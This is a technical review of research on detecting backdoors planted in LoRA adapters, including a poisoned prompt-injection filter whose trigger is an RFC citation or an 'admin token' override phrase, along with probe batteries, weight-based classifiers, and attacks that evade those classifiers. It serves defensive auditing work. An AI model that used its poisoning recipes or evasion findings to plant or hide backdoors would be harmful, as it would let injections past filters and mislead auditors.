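All of this assumes that the base model has no backdoor, but its publisher, or someone who poisoned the publisher's data, could have added one. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. The backdoor is in the official file, so a matching hash does not rule it out. Comparing the model's answers with and without an adapter would probably miss it too, since the backdoor can be present in both cases.

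An auditor can scan the base model separately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports on a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. The models tested had at most 14 billion weights. The scanner can miss triggers that vary or depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to phrases that resemble the trigger.

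## A poisoned prompt-injection filter and the tests that caught it

A company that trusts its base model and has settled its configuration still has to find out whether the adapter responds to a phrase that only the adapter's maker knows. Lelle planted a backdoor in a series of adapters, then tested them the way an auditor who had never seen the trigger would.

The adapters are the prompt-injection filters mentioned earlier. People do share filters in this form. For example, the Hugging Face user srallaba offers one as a LoRA adapter for a small model in Alibaba's Qwen family. A backdoor in such a filter would let anyone who knows the trigger send injections to the system behind it.

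Lelle trained rank-16 adapters for the model Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The data, from the company deepset, had 546 texts for training and 116 for testing, of which 60 were injections. The company's first filters had often let an injection through if harmless text accompanied it, so deepset added examples that mix the two. Without such examples, even a filter with no backdoor might let through an injection that opens with an innocent phrase, and an auditor could mistake this weakness for a backdoor.

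Lelle poisoned the data by adding copies of some injections with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front and labelling them "benign". RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards, so the trigger looks like an ordinary technical citation. 25 of these examples were enough for 100% attack success with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

That 100% comes from a single training run. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the examples, which are fixed by a number called the seed. Lelle trained three adapters with different seeds for each count from 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Average attack success rose from 31% at 15 examples to 94% at 24, although it fell from 79% at 21 to 69% at 22. Average clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8%. Lelle measured detection on these 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones, so many of the backdoors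 being tested for worked only some of the time. They are still worth catching, because an attacker who can send several differently worded injections needs only one to get through.

### What the filter learned

Lelle then put 42 phrases in front of the test injections to see which ones triggered the backdoor. The table gives the share of injections that got past two of the poisoned adapters. For a clean adapter, that share rounded to 0%.

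| Phrase in front of the injection | 25 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 81% | 90% |
| Citations of other bodies, with a section number | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 3% |

The training data contained only one RFC citation, but the filter responded to nearly all RFC citations. The effective trigger was "RFC" followed by a number. Writing it in capitals or lower case made no difference on the adapter with 50 poisoned examples. Citations of the standards bodies ISO and NIST look much the same to a person, but they worked as triggers far less often.

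*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports something similar in other backdoored language models, where alternative words also set off the harmful behaviour and the position of the trigger hardly mattered. This helps an auditor, who can find the backdoor without guessing the exact phrase. But the guess still has to be one that the model treats as close to the trigger, which may not be one that a person would consider close.

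A tester who tried a few ISO and NIST citations, assuming they represented all technical citations, would see about 17% of injections get through. That is suspicious, since a clean filter passes none, so Lelle overstates a little in arguing that this tester would miss the backdoor entirely. But the tester would not know that a different citation gets 96% through. The hint is also much fainter when the backdoor is weaker. On an adapter with 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and citations of other bodies only 4%.

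### Testing with a list of phrases

Lelle's behavioural test uses a probe battery, which is a fixed list of phrases that might resemble a trigger. The auditor puts the first phrase in front of every injection in a test set, runs the filter, and records the share that it passes as benign. Call this share r₁. The auditor repeats this for all m phrases and then computes two numbers:

mean attack rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

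outlier gap = (largest of the r values) − (mean attack rate)

Suppose one phrase out of 20 gets half the injections through and the others get none through. The mean attack rate is only 2.5%, but the outlier gap is 47.5 percentage points. If every phrase got half through, the mean would be 50% and the gap zero. The gap therefore detects a backdoor that responds to very few phrases, while the mean detects one that responds to many. On Lelle's adapter with 20 poisoned examples, the gap was 44 points and the mean 9%. With 50 examples, the gap was 68 points and the mean 32%.

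Lelle set the cut-off for each statistic at the highest value among the four clean adapters and flagged anything above it. Lelle ran the test with three versions of the battery to see how much the results depend on guessing well.

| Phrases in the battery | Statistic | AUC | Poisoned adapters caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, including the trigger | Either | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trigger but with five other RFC citations | Either | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
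| 15, with no RFC citations | Outlier gap | 0.908 | 25 of 30 |
| 15, with no RFC citations | Mean attack rate | 0.925 | 26 of 30 |

Leaving out the exact trigger did not lower recall (the share of poisoned adapters caught) as long as other RFC citations remained. Without any RFC citations, recall fell to the 83 to 87% mentioned earlier. All the missed adapters had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples. The test still caught the strong backdoors, mainly because they responded a little to other technical citations. One phrase citing an ISO standard got 35 to 38% of injections past the two strongest adapters, while the random phrases contributed almost nothing.

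These recall figures assume no false positives, but Lelle chose the cut-offs in a way that guaranteed there would be none. With the 20-phrase battery, the cut-off for the gap was 2.5 points. If a single phrase gets one of 60 injections through, the gap is 1.6 points, and if it gets two through, the gap is 3.2. One extra ordinary mistake can therefore put a clean adapter over the cut-off. Lelle later applied the test to three more clean adapters, and one of them had a gap of 3.1 points. An auditor could choose a higher cut-off, such as 10 points, at which the 20-phrase battery would still have caught about 80% of the poisoned adapters.

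### Other models and a second trigger

The same cut-offs worked on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where the test flagged all six poisoned adapters and passed the clean one. The battery again contained other RFC citations, so this result is little evidence of how well the test would work for an auditor who doesn't know what the trigger looks like. Poisoning the larger model also took less data. Fifteen poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 96%, compared with 31% on the smaller model.

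Lelle also trained adapters for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on the same poisoned data. In these adapters, a different part of the trigger, the word "per", activated the backdoor. On the two adapters with strong backdoors, phrases starting with a lower-case "per" got about 90% or more of the injections through, compared with 6 to 10% for phrases starting with anything else. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a meaningless control, worked 85 to 90% of the time. The model splits "perfunctory" into several tokens, the first of which is the same "per" that opens the trigger. In a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, Lelle admits to having no clean explanation for why the backdoor responded to different words in the two model families.

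The test caught all three poisoned Llama adapters, including one whose backdoor worked only about 30% of the time. It still caught them without the RFC citations, but this was luck, because nine of the 25 remaining phrases began with "per". An auditor can't expect one test battery designed around a suspected trigger to suit every model.

The test worked less well on a second trigger. Lelle poisoned three adapters for the 1.5B Qwen model with the phrase "system override authorized by admin token A7X", and attack success averaged 79%. This time the filter learned to respond to a combination of words. On one adapter the exact phrase worked 82% of the time, and replacing "authorized" with "approved" only reduced this to 78%. Unrelated phrases got at most about 3% of the injections through.

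When the battery contained the new trigger or close variants of it, the test caught all three adapters easily. Without them, the outlier gap didn't separate the poisoned adapters, at 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, from a clean one at 2.9. The mean attack rate did somewhat better, at 1.4%, 0.8% and 1.9% for the poisoned adapters and 0.4% for the clean one. The earlier cut-off of 0.8% catches two of the three, and the other is exactly at the cut-off. The recall of 83 to 87% therefore applies to the RFC trigger, whose effect happened to spread to other citations, and an auditor should expect lower recall for a trigger whose effect doesn't spread.

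All these adapters do the same job and use the same dataset. The attack is not limited to filters. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, poisoned adapters that turn instructions into commands for a small robot. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the trigger worked about 83% of the time, making the robot turn left instead of obeying, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed above 93%. They used far more poison than Lelle, with 300 poisoned examples to 500 clean ones, and did not try a probe battery.

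An auditor of a filter knows that the attacker wants injections to pass, and can count how often they do. To use Lelle's test on an adapter that writes stories or answers customers' questions, the auditor would first have to decide what counts as a bad answer. The planted behaviour might be a false claim about one company, which a general check for harmful text would miss.

### Measuring the adapter's changes

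Because the behavioural test depends on choosing the right phrases, Lelle also looked for a test that doesn't need any. A poisoned adapter has learned something extra, so its changes to the base model might differ measurably from a clean adapter's.

The 1.5B Qwen model has 28 layers, and Lelle's adapters change seven matrices in each, or 196 in total. For each matrix, the auditor multiplies B by A to get the change ΔW and computes its typical size:

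s = √(sum of the squares of all entries in ΔW / number of entries)

The test statistic is the standard deviation of the 196 values of s. It is zero if the adapter changes every matrix by the same typical amount, and grows as the changes become more uneven. Computing it takes less than a second on an ordinary processor and doesn't require running the adapter.

On the 1.5B model, this statistic separated the two groups perfectly. The clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001), and the poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119. It also caught the weak backdoors that the phrases had missed. Lelle chose it from 19 candidates after seeing how they performed on these same adapters, which would normally be a reason for doubt. But a useless statistic would score all four clean adapters below all 30 poisoned ones only about once in 46,000 tries, so choosing the best of 19 can't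 explain the result.

It is less clear what the statistic measures. Lelle also trained adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples. None had a working backdoor, but they scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the highest clean score. The statistic may detect poisoned data even when there is too little to create a working backdoor, which would be useful. Or it might rise whenever the training data contains a few examples that contradict the rest, in which case an honest maker with some mislabelled data would look like an attacker. Lelle's experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because every adapter trained on contradictory labels was deliberately poisoned.

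In another experiment, Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered injections, but replaced the output of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with the output from a clean adapter. This cut attack success from 73% to as little as 3% for one type of matrix, but only to 10% at best for the type whose weights had grown most under poisoning. The largest weight changes were thus not quite in the matrices the backdoor depended on most, at least in the one pair of adapters Lelle compared.

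### Why the weight test did not carry over

On Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUC of the same statistic fell to 0.645, not far above chance. The four clean adapters scored between 5.78 and 6.32 (in units of 0.00001) and the 19 poisoned ones between 5.73 and 6.42. A cut-off that passed all the clean adapters would have caught only eight of the 19. None of the other 18 statistics had an AUC above 0.70.

The training seed affected the scores more than the poisoning did. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00 whether they were clean or poisoned, and those trained with seed 42 scored between 6.23 and 6.42. A small effect of poisoning might be visible among adapters with the same seed, but an auditor who downloads a stranger's adapter doesn't know its seed and has no clean version to compare it with.

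In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) describes the drop as a failure of the test on large models, and notes that TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors, also found weight analysis much less reliable on large, complex models. But in the Hugging Face comment, Lelle reports an AUC of 1.000 again on a 14B Qwen model and suspects that something is peculiar to the 7B one. The comment doesn't give the number of adapters behind that figure. Either way, an auditor can't assume that a good result on one base model will hold on the next.

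The statistic also failed on Llama 3.2 1B, with an AUC of 0.556. Four other statistics, including the average size of the changes, separated the adapters perfectly, but Lelle had only three clean and three poisoned adapters for that model. With so few, a useless statistic would rank all the poisoned adapters higher by chance one time in 20, and Lelle again had 19 statistics to choose from.

Rank causes a simpler problem because it changes the scale of the original statistic. At ranks 8 and 32 the statistic still separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, but the cut-off from rank 16 would have passed every adapter at rank 8 and flagged every adapter at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the configuration file, train clean adapters of the same rank and set a new cut-off.

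The rest of the training recipe is harder to match. Lelle trained all the clean adapters on the same dataset for the same number of steps, but a stranger may have used a different dataset, trained for longer or changed fewer matrices. Any of these differences could easily shift the score by more than the 1% that separated clean adapters from poisoned ones. Other researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training classifiers on hundreds of adapters.

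### Searching for the trigger

The behavioural test would be much more reliable if an auditor could find the trigger instead of guessing at it. Trying every token is feasible for a small model that answers with one word. The largest vocabulary among the models Khilar tested has 151,665 tokens, so putting each one in front of 60 injections would take about 9 million runs. This search might well find a backdoor that responds to "per", but searching the same way for one that needs two tokens together would take about 1.4 trillion runs.

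Lelle tried a search that needs less compute. It starts from 64 random six-token phrases and changes one token at a time to get more injections past the filter. The search separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, but six adapters are too few to show much. According to Khilar, search methods did little better than sampling random sentences in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover hidden triggers from language models.

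Microsoft's scanner instead relies on a model reproducing some of its poisoned training data when it generates text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The check used only short texts and left out the scanner's later steps, so it doesn't contradict the scanner's good results on other models. But it suggests that the approach works only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples well.

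Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights. The method measures how strongly the fine-tuning changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. It compares these measurements with those from a few clean fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning tends to affect certain tokens strongly whatever the task. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Across two models, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. An auditor could build a probe battery around such a token and run the model on it to confirm the backdoor. But Khilar tested models with ordinary fine-tuning rather than LoRA adapters, and both models had fewer than 400 million weights.

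Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Lelle never tested against such an attacker, and anyone can practise evading the behavioural test because its code and data are public. An auditor can keep the list of phrases secret to make it harder to tune an adapter against them, but this helps little against a trigger like the second one, which almost no unrelated phrase sets off.

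## Classifiers that judge an adapter from its weights

Lelle's weight test reduced each adapter to a single number, which worked on one base model and failed on another. Another approach is to collect hundreds of adapters already known to be clean or backdoored, and train a program, called a classifier, to learn which features of the weights separate the two groups. The trained classifier judges a new adapter without running it, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger or decide in advance what a bad answer would look like.

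Three recent classifiers differ mainly in how much of the adapter they use. PEFTGuard takes about a billion numbers as input, Z-PEFT takes about 49,000, and a 2026 detector based on matrix statistics takes 20. All three examine attention, the part of each layer that determines which earlier words affect the current one. Attention has four weight matrices per layer, called query, key, value and output.

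### PEFTGuard and its 13,300 adapters

Sun and colleagues had no large collection of known backdoored adapters to learn from, so they built PADBench, a benchmark of 5,900 clean adapters and 7,400 trained on poisoned data. It covers five PEFT methods, several base models, and tasks such as sorting news stories and rating film reviews. In the poisoned sets, 5% of the training examples contained a trigger. Some triggers were rare letter groups such as "cf", some were whole sentences, and others were features with no fixed wording, such as a particular grammatical structure or a biblical style.

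PEFTGuard multiplies an adapter's B by its A for the query and value matrices of every layer and stacks the results. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so the stack has 64 matrices of 4096 × 4096 entries, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A small neural network condenses the stack and labels the adapter benign or backdoored. Because the product BA has the same shape at every rank, one classifier can handle adapters of different ranks, whereas Lelle's cut-off had to change with the rank. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on adapters of rank 256, and it was at least 96% accurate on eight other ranks between 8 and 2048.

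Sun and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each combination of base model, task, attack and PEFT method. Most combinations had 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters. They used 80% of these for training and the rest, about 50 of each kind, for testing. Accuracy, averaged over three training runs, was between 98% and 100% for every combination. On one of the text-generation tasks, an older detector that classifies a model from its internal responses to a set of queries scored 51%, about the same as guessing.

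### Singular values and a detector with 20 numbers

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, use far fewer numbers because they expect a backdoor to give ΔW a recognisable structure. They measure that structure with singular values. Any matrix of rank r is a sum of r simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each pattern responds to one combination of inputs, v, and produces one combination of outputs, u. The vectors u and v have length 1, and the patterns are at right angles to one another, so they don't overlap. The singular value σ is the strength of a pattern, and by convention σ₁ is the largest. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 patterns for each matrix.

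Two of the detector's statistics describe how evenly the strength is spread. Concentration, E, is the share that belongs to the strongest pattern:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

Entropy, H, uses the share of every pattern, pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ):

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ)

It is low when a few patterns have most of the strength and high when the patterns are about equal.

| Singular values | Shares | E | H |
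|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.64 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.916 + 2 × 0.3 × 1.204 ≈ 1.09 |

Three equal values would give the highest possible entropy, ln 3, or about 1.10.

A backdoor might move an adapter towards the first row because the rule "if the trigger appears, output this word" has only one condition and one response. A single pattern can encode it, with v detecting the trigger and u promoting the word. Answering many kinds of questions well requires many different adjustments, which spread the strength over many patterns.

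This is plausible, but it depends on the backdoor being simpler than the adapter's honest task. Lelle's filters had a simple honest task too, since they only had to choose between two labels. The concentration statistics performed close to chance on them, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. A backdoor that responds to a broad topic with varied replies also might not fit a single pattern.

The detector adds three more statistics: the largest singular value, the overall size of ΔW, and kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme weights dominate. It computes all five for each of the four attention matrices in layer 21, where clean and poisoned adapters differed most, and combines the resulting 20 numbers into a score. For each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 of each.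 It separated the two groups perfectly for all three families. An earlier version, which added the four matrices together and used only five numbers, classified 97 of 100 test adapters correctly on a Llama model.

A worked example in the paper's first version has figures that can't all be right. It lists σ₁ = 8.5 and E = 0.92 for one poisoned adapter, so the singular values add up to about 9.2. It also gives the overall size, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), as 12.3, which is impossible because the overall size can't exceed that sum. The error may affect only the illustration, but it makes results from other researchers more valuable.

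### Z-PEFT and attacks missing from the training data

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Z-PEFT* that a detector should be tested on attacks it did not encounter in training, because an auditor can't know which attack a stranger used. Their detector, also called Z-PEFT, relies on singular values too, but calculates them separately for each attention head, one of the units that compute attention in parallel within a layer. For each head it takes 16 numbers from the query change, 16 from the value change and 16 from their sum. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so an adapter becomes 32 × 32 × 3 × 16 = 49,152 numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

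Z-PEFT gets the singular values of BA from a much smaller matrix, whose size depends on the rank, so it never has to compute the full product. In one experiment, its feature extraction and training took 31 minutes. Pitzalis and colleagues stopped PEFTGuard after 24 hours, before it had completed three passes through the same training data.

Z-PEFT had an AUC of 0.9986 on unseen adapters from settings in its training data. Pitzalis and colleagues then trained on three of the four attacks on PADBench's news-sorting task and tested on the fourth. Sun and colleagues had done a similar test with longer training and a combination of three classifiers. The table compares the AUCs.

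| Trigger left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, stopped after 24 hours | PEFTGuard, from Sun and colleagues | Five-number detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| Rare letter groups | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Grammatical structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Average | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.468 |

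Z-PEFT clearly beats a PEFTGuard limited to one day of training, but not the version that Sun and colleagues trained themselves. Its main advantage is that it needs much less compute, which matters to a hub with hundreds of thousands of adapters.

The five-number detector did no better than chance, partly because the attacks were unfamiliar. But even when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack, its AUCs on three of the four attacks were only 0.41, 0.45 and 0.64. So the structure that made detection work so well on one laboratory's adapters was barely present in another's, at least in what this detector measures. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the detector was designed for four matrices and PADBench provides only two, the query and value matrices. The 20-number version might do better.

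Pitzalis and colleagues also report that Z-PEFT classified 89 to 97% of adapters correctly when they held out an attack. For these figures, they set the cut-off using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set. They acknowledge that a real auditor wouldn't know this number, so a hub should not expect the same accuracy in practice.

### How many false alarms a hub would get

None of the 50 clean adapters in each of the test sets from 2026 caused a false alarm. If the false positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms among 50 clean adapters is (1 − f)⁵⁰. This chance is still 5% when f is 5.8%, so the rate could still be nearly 6% despite a perfect result. Pooling the three model families gives 150 clean adapters and lowers this limit to about 2%, although each family was calibrated separately.

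Even a 1% false positive rate would be a serious problem on a large hub, because malicious adapters are probably rare. Suppose a hub has a million adapters and one in 10,000 is malicious. A detector with that false positive rate and 99% recall would flag about 99 malicious adapters and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| On the hub | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
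| Passed | 1 | 989,901 |

The detector raises 10,098 alarms, of which 99 (about 1%) are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Showing that a detector is this accurate would require testing it on about 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm, more than twice the number of adapters in PADBench.

Such a detector could still be useful for deciding what to examine more closely. It reduces a million adapters to about 10,000 and misses only one malicious adapter. Suppose the hub then ran a behavioural test on those 10,000, with 85% recall and another 1% false positive rate. If the two tests' errors were independent, about 84 malicious and 100 clean adapters would remain, few enough to investigate individually. But an innocent adapter with unusual training might well be flagged by both tests, so more than 100 clean ones could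 remain.

The adapters on a real hub are also much more varied than the clean ones in these experiments. Aharon and colleagues found that many were trained for different base models or barely work. Differences in training recipe can cause false alarms. Khilar's test, which was applied to fully fine-tuned models rather than adapters, wrongly flagged two of six clean models whose recipe differed from that of the reference models. Rescaling every model's changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoor. That is encouraging, but six models are too few to show how well the test would work across thousands of different recipes.

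### Whether the classifiers learned to recognise backdoors

A classifier learns whatever separates the backdoored adapters in its training data from the clean ones. If one group of researchers makes all the backdoored adapters in a similar way, that difference may be the backdoor itself or a side effect of how they inserted the backdoor.

Many of the planted outputs were simple. In the adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues poisoned, the trigger produced a word like "HACKED". They checked whether this word was visible in the weights by taking the strongest pattern in one matrix and listing the 20 vocabulary items it promoted most. With 5% poisoned data, the first word of the "HACK" type ranked about fifth on average. With 1%, it was usually missing, as it was for clean adapters. There is no such word to look for in an adapter that recommends a particular product or writes slightly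 insecure code.

PADBench includes equally simple cases. The planted answer was always "idiot" on a question-answering task and "World" on the news task. But PEFTGuard did just as well on adapters whose triggers led to varied toxic replies, so simple outputs can't fully explain its results.

A better reason for doubt is that PEFTGuard usually did poorly when Sun and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on another. Accuracy was at most 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations of the four attacks on the news task, and in six it was exactly 50%, which is what a classifier gets by giving every adapter the same label. The AUCs were better, between 0.66 and 0.99, so the scores contained some information about unfamiliar backdoors. But the cut-off was in the wrong place, and an auditor without examples of the new attack couldn't have known where to move it. Training on three attacks instead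 of one raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

A PEFTGuard classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters had an AUC of 0.000 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. It ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Z-PEFT also tended to rank them the wrong way round, with an AUC of 0.263 when Pitzalis and colleagues left AdaLoRA out of its training data. Both classifiers had evidently learned a feature that indicates poisoning in one kind of adapter and no poisoning in another.

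When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on AdaLoRA adapters, it classified all the test adapters correctly, even though the triggers in those adapters worked only 11% of the time. PEFTGuard seems to detect training on poisoned data, whether or not that training produced a working backdoor, much as Lelle's statistic did. Sun and colleagues consider catching weak backdoors an advantage, and it may be, since few honest makers train on poisoned data. But an honest maker might teach an adapter to answer a certain phrase with a fixed reply, such as a shop's opening hours, which, like a backdoor, is a rule with one condition and one response.

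To control for this problem, Khilar also trained models on decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but led to honest behaviour, so that a method could not succeed merely by noticing that some phrase was special. Adding clean adapters with harmless special phrases to PADBench would show whether the classifiers can distinguish them from backdoored adapters.

The benchmark is also less diverse than its size suggests. According to its inventory, 8,300 of the 13,300 adapters come from a single dataset, in which the trigger is a sentence mentioning Manchester United. When the researchers held out one rank at a time, Z-PEFT detected this attack at the unseen rank with an AUC of at least 0.96. Its AUC was only 0.635 on a related dataset in which the trigger is a single odd word, although its training data covered many other attacks, tasks and ranks.

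Pitzalis and colleagues also measured which statistics contributed most to Z-PEFT's decisions. For rare letter groups these were mainly concentration and kurtosis, while for AdaLoRA the main one was stable rank, another measure of how evenly the strength is spread. No single layer or attention head was consistently important. This fits several side effects of poisoning better than one mark shared by all backdoors.

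All these detectors also need a supply of known clean adapters for each base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters from three model families and found that the family affected the weight statistics more than poisoning did. PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the adapter matrices have different dimensions. Khilar quotes a similar conclusion from the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), that weight analysis works best when the auditor has a reference set. For a popular base model, a hub could train a few hundred adapters itself. Sun and colleagues got 97% accuracy with only 100 training adapters, though on an attack the classifier had been trained on.

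### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against attackers who alter a backdoored adapter's weights to get past it. Random changes never worked, even when they were large enough to damage the adapter. Attackers who trained their own copy of the detector on the same data did better.

In one of these trials, the detector classified 34% of the backdoored adapters as clean. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97%, and the attack success rate averaged 94% across the altered adapters. In another trial, about 65% passed, also with no loss of accuracy, and attack success averaged 79%. Stronger changes got every adapter past the detector but reduced attack success to below 50%.

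Sun and colleagues are too generous when they conclude from this that PEFTGuard is robust because attackers lose so much performance by evading it. An attacker needs only one adapter that passes and still works. The 79% average has a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, so some of those adapters must have kept a strong backdoor while others lost most of theirs, and the attacker can publish one of the strong ones.

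*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later reported a worse result for PEFTGuard, which caught none of a new kind of backdoored adapter in tests on four target models.

PEFTGuard also passed every clean adapter in those tests, but a detector that passes everything would do the same, so the lack of false alarms doesn't show that it can tell clean adapters from malicious ones. Hub operators who looked only at the number of complaints from honest makers would have thought the detector was working perfectly.

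Nobody has reported testing the other classifiers in this way, so there is less evidence about them. Pitzalis and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the detector for future work. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't adapt. They suggest that hiding the structure they look for would make the backdoor less effective, but they didn't test this. In Khilar's experiments, evading detection didn't make the backdoor less effective, which is a reason not to count on such a trade-off.

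A hub can make evasion harder by keeping its classifier and some of its training adapters secret. Keeping only the classifier secret may not be enough, because the attackers in Sun and colleagues' trials made their changes using only a copy of the PEFTGuard classifier trained on the same data. The hub can also retrain whenever researchers discover a new kind of backdoor, but until it has examples to train on, it may keep approving adapters with that kind of backdoor.

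## Making a model describe what an adapter changed

A weight classifier may flag an adapter, but its score doesn't show what the adapter does. Since there is no source code to read, researchers have tried training a model to describe how an adapter has changed it. This is harder than assigning labels, which is already difficult. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from LoRA weights alone which emotions an adapter's training texts expressed, and reached an AUC of only 0.61.

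### Training an interpreter

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, use one LoRA adapter to make a model describe what another has changed. To train this interpreter, they needed thousands of adapters with known effects, so they chose each effect first and then trained an adapter to produce it. For a topic such as Harry Potter, they had a language model answer 270 questions as a devoted fan would. They then trained a rank-1 adapter to answer that way, but only if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is" and three specific digits. When the code was wrong or missing, training penalised any departure from the base model's usual answers. They made 4,760 such adapters, each with its own topic and a random code, and kept 100 for testing.

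During training, the software loads one of these adapters together with the interpreter, so that each matrix in the model computes

y = W₀x + BAx + B′A′x

where BA is the adapter to be described and B′A′ is the interpreter. It then asks, "What topic have you been trained on?" Only B′ and A′ can change, and training adjusts them to reduce

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to token i of the correct answer. If the answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 0.22) / 2 ≈ 0.46. If both probabilities rise to 0.99, it falls to 0.01. The next step does the same with a different adapter. One interpreter has to serve all 4,660 training adapters, so it can't simply learn a single answer. It has to make use of whatever trace each adapter leaves in the model's computation.

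The training adapters are cheap to make. For the model Qwen3 4B, each one took 29 seconds on one high-end graphics card, so all 4,660 cost about $75 at the rental price that Goel and colleagues assume. This excludes the cost of generating the text and training the interpreter.

For the test, they attached the interpreter to each of the 100 remaining adapters and asked the same question without the code. Another language model graded the answers from 1 (unrelated to the real topic) to 5 (practically the same). The table compares the average grades with those for two other methods, asking the model directly and guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions.

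| Base model | Direct question | 20 questions, no trigger | Interpreter, no trigger | 20 questions with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.29 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.71 | 4.72 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.14 | 4.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.82 | 4.62 |

The interpreter did about as well without the trigger as ordinary questioning did with it. This is an advantage over Lelle's probe battery, which works only if some phrase on the list resembles the trigger. The interpreter also did well with adapters of rank up to 64 and when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code (grades of 4.58 to 4.66 on Qwen3 4B).

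However, this interpreter had learned to describe only one kind of change. Goel and colleagues trained another to summarise the news stories that an adapter had learned, and it averaged 4.22 and 4.56 on two base models. When they tried each interpreter on the other's adapters, the averages were between 1.08 and 1.25, hardly better than asking the model directly. All 100 adapters used to test the first interpreter had a hidden topic, so its grades don't show how it would describe a harmless adapter.

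### The trigger remains hidden

Goel and colleagues also trained interpreters to name the three digits of the code instead of the topic. The interpreters failed on all 100 test adapters for each of the five base models. This is no better than random guessing, which would be right about one time in a thousand.

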